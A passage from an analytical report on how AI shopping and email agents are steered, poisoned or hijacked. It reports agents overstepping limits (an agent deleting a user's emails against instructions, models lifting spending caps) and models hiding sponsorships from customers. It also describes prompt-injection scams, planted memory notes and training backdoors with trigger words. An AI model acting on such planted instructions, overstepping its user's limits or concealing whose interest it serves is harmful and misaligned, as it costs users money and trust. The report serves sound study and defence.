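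The price-equivalent study can't show a trend, because its main model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The newest models known to be in the four main studies date from July 2026, apart from a September version of Jev, so there is little evidence about later models.

### People are swayed too

One objection is that badges and top positions also sway human shoppers. If people lose just as much when they shop for themselves, steering is no reason to avoid an agent.

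ABxLab offers the most direct comparison between people and agents. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs of products. An added sentence shifted their choices by 9.9 points, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. Cherep and colleagues compare the average of these four numbers, about 7 points, with 13 to 31 for the models and conclude that agents are more biased than people.

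That conclusion is too strong. The average counts a preference for cheaper and better-rated products as a weakness, though most users would want their agent to have it. In response to the added sentences alone, 9 of the 17 models shifted less than people did in the trials that both completed. Others shifted much more, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 37 points and GPT-4.1 at 30. The human figures are also imprecise because they come from only 30 people, and only the effect of the added sentences was statistically significant.

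Wadi and Ma compared five models with data on real shoppers and found that the agents looked at more products than the shoppers did and were less affected by rank when deciding which ones to inspect. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages, which seems to conflict with this finding, although most people wouldn't get far through 88 pages either. CAVEAT and the studies by Besbes and Buecheler didn't compare agents with human shoppers.

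*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that an assistant can correctly rank the best option and still lead a person to choose a worse one by showing an alternative next to it. Letting the agent make the choice may avoid this problem, although the overall benefit depends on how the market adjusts.

The objection is therefore partly right. Some agents resist sales wording better than people do, and an agent saves its user time. Whether a user benefits from an agent depends a lot on the model and on how clearly the user says what they want.

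### When many buyers use the same model

Many agents run on the same model, which would matter even if agents were no easier to sway than people. People react to a sales message in different ways, and some dislike it. Suppose the cue in the worked example attracts half of the buyers (b = 0.8) and repels the other half equally strongly (b = −0.8). Buyers then choose the more expensive item about 37% of the time, and the cue adds only about 12 cents to the average purchase. If every buyer uses one model with b = 0.8, they choose that item 55% of the time, and the cue adds $1.17.

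Models also differ from each other. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the scarcity notice in 95% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them in 19%. Agents' choices would therefore vary more in a market with several popular models than in a market with only one.

When many customers' agents run on the same model, sellers can also find out cheaply what works. A seller can run the model thousands of times in private, then use the best sentence on all of those customers. Buecheler and colleagues tested this on a small scale, with nine sentences for each of five pairs of headphones. In a fresh test, the best sentence's value, measured as a share of the product's price, was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine.

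Competition limits this advantage. If both products in the worked example carry the cue, b is added to both scores and cancels out, and the more expensive item returns to 35% of choices. Lasting advantages are probably those the marketplace controls and can sell, such as the first position on the page, because rivals can't all have it the way they can all copy a sentence.

Dependence on one model would also make sales less predictable for sellers. Besbes and colleagues found that agents often concentrate their purchases on a few products, and that an update to the model can sharply change which ones. But a provider can fix a weakness for all its users at once, which nobody can do for human shoppers.

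### Ordinary marketing and deception

Steering an agent is ordinary marketing when the seller's claims are true and the agent can find every fact that matters before it pays. The same method becomes deception when a false claim or hidden fact leads the agent to buy something the user would have refused had they known the truth.

| Method | Ordinary marketing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A paid slot with a clear label | An advert disguised as an independent result |
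| Reviews | Displaying real reviews prominently | Inventing reviews or suppressing bad ones |
| Discounts | A former price that the shop really charged | A made-up former price |
| Scarcity | A notice that matches the stock | A notice that doesn't |
| Extras | An offer that the agent can accept or ignore | An item that the shop adds to the cart by itself and the agent doesn't notice |

Li and colleagues excluded the deceptive versions of these methods from CAVEAT, so the losses measured there came from true information. A user can evidently lose more to honest marketing than to a small lie, since an invented discount on a product that was already the best buy costs the user nothing.

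Drip pricing is harder to classify. Li and colleagues point out that regulators restrict it because it can create a misleading impression even when every statement is true. The US Federal Trade Commission has had a rule on unfair or deceptive fees since 2025. Suppose one shop lists shoes at $62 and adds a compulsory $15 fee on the last page, while another charges $70 in total. The first shop has deceived the agent if the fee appears only after payment. But if the agent sees the $77 total and pays anyway, it had all the facts and should have gone back to compare.

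Going back takes an agent very little effort, but agents don't reliably do it. GPT-5.6-Terra, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6-Sol, bought the product with the misleading first price in 35 of 60 runs when drip pricing was the only steering method, even though the product's page showed the full price.

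## Agents that already favour a brand: altered memory, tampered training and paid placement

A shopping agent can favour a brand before it has seen any product pages. A company may have secretly added a note to the agent's memory, somebody may have tampered with the model's training, or a sponsor may be paying the provider. In each case, the user asks an ordinary question and gets an answer that somebody else has biased. The word "compromised" fits altered memory and tampered training much better than it fits paid placement.

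### Notes planted in an agent's memory

Many assistants have a memory, which stores facts and preferences, such as a request for formal replies, for use in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant promotional notes in these memories, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

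Companies usually did this through a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The button is a link that opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, which the user wanted, but it also asks the assistant to remember the company favourably. The user gets the summary and may never notice the second request.

This text reaches the agent in the same place as the user's own words, whereas most prompt injections arrive inside an email or a web page. A model trained to ignore every instruction on a web page might still follow this one, because the user appears to have typed it.

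A hostile instruction on a product page works only while the page is in the agent's context, but a note in memory carries over into later conversations, where the assistant treats it as one of the user's own preferences. The badge in the earlier worked example cost the user an average of $1.17 per purchase. A note that swayed the agent as strongly would cost the same average amount on every similar purchase until somebody deleted it. By then, the user would probably have forgotten the click that planted the note. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance director whose company signs a contract worth millions because of a button the director clicked weeks before.

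Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto a computer without the owner's informed consent and keeps showing adverts. The planted notes also arrive without clear consent, stay in the user's assistant and repeatedly promote the same brand. The comparison also fits because every case involved a real business rather than a criminal gang, and one of the businesses sold security products. Several had apparently used ready-made tools, which their makers advertise as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often. Biased recommendations are harder to notice than adware, which tends to be annoying, because they look like any other recommendation.

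Microsoft's figure of 50 is a count of attempts. It didn't establish for each link whether an assistant stored the note, whether a later recommendation changed or whether anybody bought anything. It found that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and several tricks that people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. The figure is also a poor guide to how many people were exposed, since one link could reach thousands of users or none. The report is strong evidence that ordinary businesses try to do this, but it shows little about how much they gain. Most of the examples Microsoft published aimed to get a website cited or recommended in answers, so we can only guess how they would affect an agent that spends money.

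When a note in an agent's memory changes what it recommends, it is accurate to call the agent compromised, as Microsoft does, because an outsider has altered its memory for the outsider's own benefit. A user who clicked a button for a summary authorised only the summary. Some cases will be trivial. For example, a cooking website might get an agent to remember it as a good source of recipes, and a user who already likes the site would hardly object.

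### Backdoors in shopping agents

Developers often build an agent by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on examples of the task. These examples may come from public collections or outside contractors. An attacker who supplies a few of them can use them to plant a backdoor, training the model to do what the attacker wants when it encounters a certain cue. The cue can be an everyday word like "sneakers", so ordinary customers set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

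Researchers have built such agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes one that preferred Adidas. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that bought a particular product whenever they came across it. In *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), the agent bought one particular high-priced item for anyone who asked for sneakers, whatever else the customer had said they wanted.

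| Demonstration | What the agent did | Attack success rate | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Searched only for Adidas when the user wanted sneakers | 100% | Some of the training examples, or the training itself |
| Yang and colleagues | Chose Adidas whenever it appeared in normal search results | 78% | The same |
| Wang and colleagues, *BadAgent* | Bought the attacker's product when it appeared in the shop | 94–100% | The model, which others must then adopt |
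| Muhamed and colleagues | Bought one high-priced item when the user wanted sneakers | 91% | Some of the fine-tuning examples |

The Adidas agents also served sneaker buyers worse. WebShop scores each purchase by how well it matches the request. On sneaker requests, the agent that searched only for Adidas averaged 48, against 62 to 65 for agents without the backdoor. The agent whose backdoor activated only when Adidas appeared in the results averaged 40, against 55 to 64 for agents without it. Scores on requests for other products hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those would have seen nothing wrong. A detection method that Yang and colleagues tried missed more than 80% of the tampered cases.

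The success rates are high partly because the researchers tested under conditions that favoured the attack. In *BadAgent*, half of the fine-tuning examples were tampered with. Muhamed and colleagues planted only two shopping sessions, but to find the worst case, they picked those two after training and testing hundreds of versions of the model. In their other experiments, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples they planted. So 91% overstates what a careless attacker would achieve, and a developer who checks for this weakness with randomly chosen examples could badly underestimate it.

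These attacks are difficult mainly because few sellers can get at the data that trains a shopping agent, whereas anyone with a seller's account can write a product description. The *BadAgent* attacker gets around this by publishing a tampered model and hoping that other people build on it. A small shop that builds its assistant from a free model is therefore probably more exposed than a large company that trains its own. All of these demonstrations used small models, with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and none of the papers describes a shopping backdoor in a product that people use, so there is evidence that the attack is possible but little evidence of how likely it is.

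A backdoored agent is compromised only if an outsider put the backdoor there. A provider could train the same preference into its own agent after signing a contract with a shoe company, but that would be paid favouritism. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to know who supplied the training data and who was paying whom.

### Sponsored flights

A provider that wants a model to favour a sponsor can instruct it to, without retraining it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington tested how 23 models respond to such instructions. Each model acted as the assistant of a flight-booking website that had sponsorship deals with certain airlines, and the website's instructions gently encouraged it to favour them. The model then had to advise a customer choosing between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one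 for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. A customer who took the sponsored flight would pay at least $500 more for much the same journey.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Letting the models reason before answering widened this gap, mostly because they then recommended the sponsored flight to wealthy customers more often. Those customers may feel the loss less, but they still pay more without getting anything extra.

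In another experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Most models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so about 94% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, but it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship.

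The most worrying result concerned payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. A user in financial trouble asked for advice from an assistant instructed to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the loans in at most 1% of cases, while the other nine models in this test suggested them in at least 60%.

When Wu and colleagues instead told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. For reasons nobody has explained, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in some conditions more than 90% of the time.

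Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on two older OpenAI models and ten open models that Wu's team hadn't tested. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. The study also replicated the payday loan result. The open models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

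The replication also shows that the exact percentages depend heavily on how replies are judged. Both teams used an AI model to decide whether each reply had recommended the sponsored flight. When Maier and colleagues had three different models judge the same replies from the open models, the rate was 47%, 65% or 71%. The general finding that many models favour a sponsor seems solid, but a ten-point difference between two models in different studies could easily come from the choice of judge.

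Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the customer's request, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% on the open models and to zero on OpenAI's. However, the sentence also made price the deciding factor. That is enough to choose between two flights that differ in little else, but someone choosing a laptop or a hotel can't as easily reduce what they want to one number.

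### Sponsored books

The flight studies had no human customers, but Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers' software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to an agent running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

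| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Agent, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Agent with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Agent with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

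The last column is an average accuracy score in which anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

Talking to an agent had little effect by itself on how often shoppers chose sponsored books. That rate rose sharply when the agent had instructions to persuade. Agents with those instructions wrote much longer descriptions of the sponsored books, and often added caveats to the others or described them perfunctorily. Disparaging the alternatives was more closely linked to a sponsored choice than praising the sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation.

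Disclosure helped people recognise the promotion but did little to protect them from it. The share of participants who ended up with a sponsored book fell from 61.2% without labels to 55.5% with them, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Labels may still have some effect, since the margin of error allows for a true reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would have left nearly half of the participants with a sponsored book. The comparison is also less certain because the group with labels took part a few weeks later. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the way the agent was arguing.

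It is much less clear that anybody was worse off. Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book rather than swap it for $1, with no clear difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive agent and by about one point in the search group. Most people who had kept a promoted book still wanted it. The sponsored books were presumably as good as the rest, because the software had picked them at random from popular lists.

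Neither line of research shows real people suffering a clear loss, because the flight studies involve no real customers and the book study involves no clear loss. An experiment in which real customers spend their own money and the sponsored product is plainly worse value would be more informative than either.

### Is hidden sponsorship as bad as hijacking?

Someone who overpays by $600 may not care whether a hacker or a sponsor was behind it. The case for treating the two alike can be set out as follows:

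1. People who hand a choice to an agent expect it to act for them.
2. A sponsored agent acts partly for the sponsor.
3. If the sponsorship is hidden, the user can't allow for it, and would object if they knew.
4. The user can lose as much money this way as through hijacking.
5. What harms the victim of a hijacking is the agent's secret service to somebody else and the loss that follows, whoever that somebody is.
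6. Hidden sponsorship therefore harms the user in the same way as hijacking.

People's expectations are less clear than the argument requires. In the survey mentioned earlier, most shoppers thought that shopping agents should work for them, but far fewer believed that they do. Shoppers also deal with salespeople on commission all the time, and nobody calls a salesperson compromised. But customers know whom a salesperson works for, and they may not know this about an assistant that also helps with their homework and health worries. This explains the difference better than persuasiveness does, since research cited in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* found that AI models are about as persuasive as people. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) adds that a chatbot's users may not even know that other products exist, whereas a shop has them on the next shelf.

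Hardly anyone would knowingly pay double for the same flight, but in the book study, most people who learned about the sponsorship kept their choice. So the argument that users would object is strong when the sponsored product is worse value, but weak when it is about as good as the others.

Hijacking and hidden sponsorship can cost a buyer the same amount in a single purchase, but the losses tend to differ in kind. A hijacker may empty a mailbox or send the parcel to another address. A sponsor normally wants a sale, and the buyer receives a real product. But a hijacker has to reach each victim's agent, while a provider can quickly bias the agents of all its users. Hidden sponsorship could therefore harm each person less and still cost the public more in total.

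The argument is therefore sound about harm, but it doesn't show that a sponsored agent is compromised, which also requires interference by an outsider. Better defences against outsiders would not protect the user from the sponsor. If a provider promises impartial advice but secretly takes payment to favour a brand, it deceives the user, not the agent. That may be a worse breach of trust than a security flaw, and disclosure law, covered in a later section, deals with it more directly.

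### Free services, labels and current policies

Advertising also lets many people who can't or won't pay for a subscription use a capable assistant. It needn't make the assistant much worse at its work. In *Ads that Talk Back*, instructing models to serve adverts lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues reply that free access is worth less if the advice is worse. If a subscription without adverts cost $10 a month, a free user would save $120 a year, and overpaying by $600 for one sponsored flight would cancel five years of savings. This argument applies much more strongly to adverts that change the advice than to adverts that appear beside it, which the user can ignore.

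OpenAI says that the adverts in ChatGPT run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers. It began testing them in the United States in February 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) they had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails* sets out the terms of the US test. Adults on the Free and Go plans see adverts, while people on more expensive plans don't. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI labels the adverts as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports that OpenAI chooses adverts by the topic of the chat and, for users who have turned on personalised adverts, also by past chats.

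Other providers have made different choices. Maier and colleagues note that Google has shown adverts in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, since May 2025. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared providers' documented policies in May. It lists Claude as free of adverts and reports that companies can't pay for a place in Perplexity's product listings.

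The book study gives some support to the separation that OpenAI describes. When the agent listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of participants picked a sponsored one, compared with 55.5% when it argued for the sponsored books and clearly labelled them. Keeping the sponsor out of the agent's reasoning seems to protect people far better than disclosing the sponsorship. The study's neutral condition differs from ChatGPT's adverts, though, because its books had no labels and were part of the agent's recommendations, whereas ChatGPT's adverts appear below the answer.

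Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI follows its policy. The flight studies measured what models do when a website tells them to favour a sponsor, not whether ChatGPT's own answers favour its advertisers. The policy covers ChatGPT but not the assistants that travel agencies and shops build on OpenAI models with their own instructions. Wu and colleagues argue that both these websites and the companies that make the models should be responsible for how the assistants behave.

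A "Sponsored" label is also useful only if the user reads it before the purchase. If an agent compares forty products and buys one, the user may see only the receipt. The agent would have to include the disclosure when it asks the user to confirm the purchase, ideally with the price of the best unsponsored alternative.

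## What has happened outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers' tests, which this section calls demonstrations. The section separates these from attempts and losses to show what has happened to ordinary users. An attempt is a hostile instruction found in real use, whether or not an agent obeyed it. A loss is a documented harm to a real person.

Researchers have demonstrated many attacks. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Headlines can make a demonstration sound like a theft. For example, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers a test by Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten models lifted the spending caps that users had set. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were also demonstrations, since nobody has shown that a user lost data through them.

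### Google's scan of the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of known injections. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it seemed out of place, and people checked the results. These later steps were needed because most of the matching pages were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

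Many of the remaining instructions were fairly harmless. Some were pranks, including one that told assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Some website owners asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries, while others told assistants to promote their business over its rivals. Other owners wanted to keep AI away, and one site tried to lure it to a page of endless text.

The malicious instructions were meant to steal data or delete files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* adds that some told the AI to collect login details and email them to the attacker. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, most of them crude, and thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. Researchers had published much better attacks in 2025, but hardly anyone seemed to be using them.

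Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive leaves out most social media and all private mail, so the scan couldn't detect attacks on email agents. The phishing emails that Barracuda found in October, reported by Mascellino, are more direct evidence of attempts to attack those agents.

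### What the attackers wanted

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its web monitoring data for hostile instructions. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) found that the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

Four of the twelve cases it describes in detail were attempts to spend the user's money. One page tried to sign the user up for a paid plan, and another asked for a donation. A third told agents to buy a pair of running shoes for $45, supposedly half price. The fourth demanded $5,000 through PayPal.

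Unit 42 rated each case by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which attacks worked. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if every agent that read it ignored it. Unit 42 also presents a scam page selling "military glasses" as the first real-world bypass of an AI advert checker. The page contained 24 separate injections meant to get the advert approved, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working checker.

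The promotional notes that Microsoft found companies trying to plant in assistants' memories also count as attempts.

### A real $3 licence

The earlier example of a font with a false $3 licence resembles a scam that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posed as software documentation, and text aimed at AI agents presented buying a $3 licence as a routine step in a programming task. An agent that paid in cryptocurrency would get a fake licence key.

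Zscaler traced ten similar websites to the same group. One of them is the running-shoe page from Unit 42's report, so adding up the cases in the two reports would count some of this activity twice.

The second campaign copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI models that the copy was the official site.

Zscaler then tested both attacks on 26 models. For the first, it built an agent that could browse and make simulated payments with no spending limit. Four models made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The missing limit probably made little difference, because few users would set one below $3.

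The fake DeBank site fooled GPT-5.4 when the model also had other web pages but not the real site, and it fooled Claude Sonnet 4.5 when that model saw nothing else. None of the models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site.

All the payments Zscaler documented took place in its own test, though it writes that these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger sums than the licence fee, and Zscaler suggests that those payments came from earlier scams. The site also took cards, and outsiders can't see whether any card payments went through. Even a $3 payment could have come from a person, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

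### A label that outran the evidence

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news about AI and classifies events as "incidents" if harm has occurred. Its entry on the two campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, mentions "financial losses" and describes the harm as "realized, not just potential". Both statements are tagged as AI-generated.

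Zscaler's report doesn't support either statement. It documents two attempts and a demonstration, but no payment by a victim's agent. The phrase about real-world impact may have caused the errors in the software-written entry. Losses may still have happened, but a researcher who counts the monitor's incidents would record one here without evidence.

### An email tool that copied its users' mail

The best-documented case involving email is postmark-mcp, a tool that let AI agents send messages through the email service Postmark. It looked official, but Postmark was not involved. The security company Koi, which discovered the problem in September 2025, reported that somebody had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a site where developers share software.

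The first 15 versions of the postmark-mcp package worked properly. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the next version to 17 September. That version had one extra line of code that sent an outsider a blind copy of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of malicious software, confirms this behaviour and credits the information to Google's open-source security team.

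The model did what the user asked, and the tool made the extra copy without notifying the model. The attack used no prompt injection, so it wasn't hijacking, but if tools count as part of the agent, the agent was still compromised.

The amount of mail the outsider got is much harder to estimate. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, which gives about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the outsider would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Koi calls this a "guestimate". ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in total before the tool's removal, so 1,500 a week can't have been typical for long. Some of those downloads were presumably of the harmless versions, and one developer may have downloaded the tool several times. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* gives Koi's range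 without the words "a day", so it looks like a total, but adds that the true number may have been smaller.

Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim, and nobody else has documented whose mail was exposed. Still, some people were very probably harmed, because anyone who sent mail with the altered version lost some privacy. Koi mentions password resets and invoices among the exposed messages, which businesses send to their customers, so many of the victims may never have used an agent. The developer deleted the tool from npm after Koi got in touch, but this didn't remove it from computers where it was already installed.

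### A cryptocurrency transfer

The clearest loss of money involved Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency, rather than an email or shopping agent. On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X manipulated its chatbot, Grok, into posting a payment command, and Bankrbot carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that tokens worth about $155,000 to $200,000 left a wallet assigned to Grok. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's posts, but its developers left out that protection when they rewrote the agent.

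Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned, which would leave roughly $31,000 to $40,000 outstanding. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies most of the steps with "reportedly", but the transfer appears on a public blockchain. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classifies the harm as realised, and in this case the evidence supports that classification.

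As of early December 2026, there seems to be no similarly well-documented case of an outsider manipulating an email agent into sending spam or a shopping agent into buying goods.

### Accidents without an attacker

Agents have sent spam and deleted mail by accident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

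The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during "compaction", when the software shortens the older parts of a long conversation to fit the model's context. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as calling it a "rookie mistake".

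Accounts of the harm differ. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says "hundreds", but the AI Incident Database says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. That wording seems too weak, since Yue wrote that she had watched the agent race through her inbox. In the screenshots that Willison (2026) describes, the agent planned to put old emails in the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

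A few weeks earlier, the software engineer Chris Boyd had given an OpenClaw agent access to his text messages. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed other contacts at random. Boyd blamed badly made software, and there is no sign of an attacker.

Safety testing has also caused an accident, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August. Human Resources Director covered the disclosure in *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

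### Why losses may go unreported

The list of confirmed losses is short, but it may be incomplete because many victims would have little chance of finding out. Someone using postmark-mcp would have seen each email go out normally, and the agent in F-Secure's test almost never told its user about the leak.

Payment records may not reveal these incidents either. When an agent pays a scammer with the user's saved card, the bank may see an ordinary approved purchase. A user who disputes the charge will probably say that they don't recognise it or that the goods never came. The bank would record a common kind of complaint, with nothing to show that an agent was involved.

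Better records could make these cases easier to identify. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party to a disputed purchase received. But this works only for purchases that use the protocol, and by late November most agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages.

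Some kinds of loss are much more likely to become public than others. In this example, all the percentages are invented:

| | $3 false licence | $5,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who notice the payment | 5% | 95% |
| Of those, the share who work out that somebody tricked the agent | 10% | 50% |
| Of those, the share who make it public | 2% | 10% |
| Victims for each public report | 10,000 | 21 |

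With these numbers, 20,000 people could each lose $3 and only two of them would report it publicly. If 200 people each lost $5,000, about ten would report it. The lack of reports is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that agents are often losing large sums, but we can infer very little from it about small payments.

The same reasoning applies to email. A large wave of spam from hijacked agents would be hard to miss because some of the thousands of recipients would complain, but an agent could copy mail for years without anyone noticing. The cryptocurrency theft may be the clearest case partly because both the command and the payment were public.

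### Older fraud is still easier

The list may also be short because criminals have had little reason to attack agents. Google points out that attackers weigh the effort of an attack against its benefits. Prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably.

Deceiving people still works well. *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a million-email fraud campaign built around company chief executives. Criminals who exploit interest in AI also often target the person. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a fake agent that people install themselves. It then replaces their cryptocurrency wallets with copies that steal their passwords.

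Older fraud, which targets people, also has many more potential victims. Agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday 2026. If a fake shop attracted people and agents in that proportion, and agents were ten times as likely to fall for it, they would still account for only about 0.16% of its sales.

This is a good explanation for why losses might really be rare, even if the public record misses much of what agents have lost. Criminals may still target agents, because a scammer who already has a fake website can add text aimed at them for almost nothing. The site in Zscaler's first campaign targeted both people and agents.

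The economics may also be changing quickly as agent orders grow. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported in September that a group of global banks feared shopping agents could expose card details. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and criminals can use AI to automate attacks.

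## Safeguards and how far they work

Developers can train a model to resist attackers, or they can limit the damage a compromised agent can do. There are good reasons to doubt that a model can learn to ignore every instruction from a stranger, so training may not be enough by itself.

### Can a model learn to ignore strangers?

Developers train models on examples of prompt injection so that the models keep to the user's task. OpenAI trains its Atlas browser agent this way, but thinks that prompt injection, like scams against people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

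Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, offer an argument for this view. They imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A useful agent has to act on some of the things other people tell it, such as that a manager has approved a refund.
2. The agent can't check all of these claims.
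3. An attacker can therefore make a false claim that looks exactly like a true one.
4. An agent that sees the same thing in both cases will act equally often in both.
5. Making the agent refuse more of these false claims therefore also makes it refuse more true ones.

Suppose the agent pays the refund with probability p when it sees this email. The chance of a mistake is p if the claim is false and 1 − p if it is true. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays 30% of the time pays 30% of the impostors and refuses 70% of the honest colleagues.

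The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the agent can't tell the two cases apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such cases may not exist everywhere. If the agent could look up the approval in the company's records, the problem would disappear for that email. They reply that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each check covers only some of them. This is plausible for an agent with broad powers, but less convincing for one that can do only a few harmful things, because its developer could require a reliable check before each one.

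The argument also applies much better to deception than to hijacking. It gives no reason why a model couldn't learn to ignore a plain order from a stranger to forward bank statements. Most human assistants would ignore such an order, but a good forgery of their boss's approval might fool them.

### Testing the argument on email

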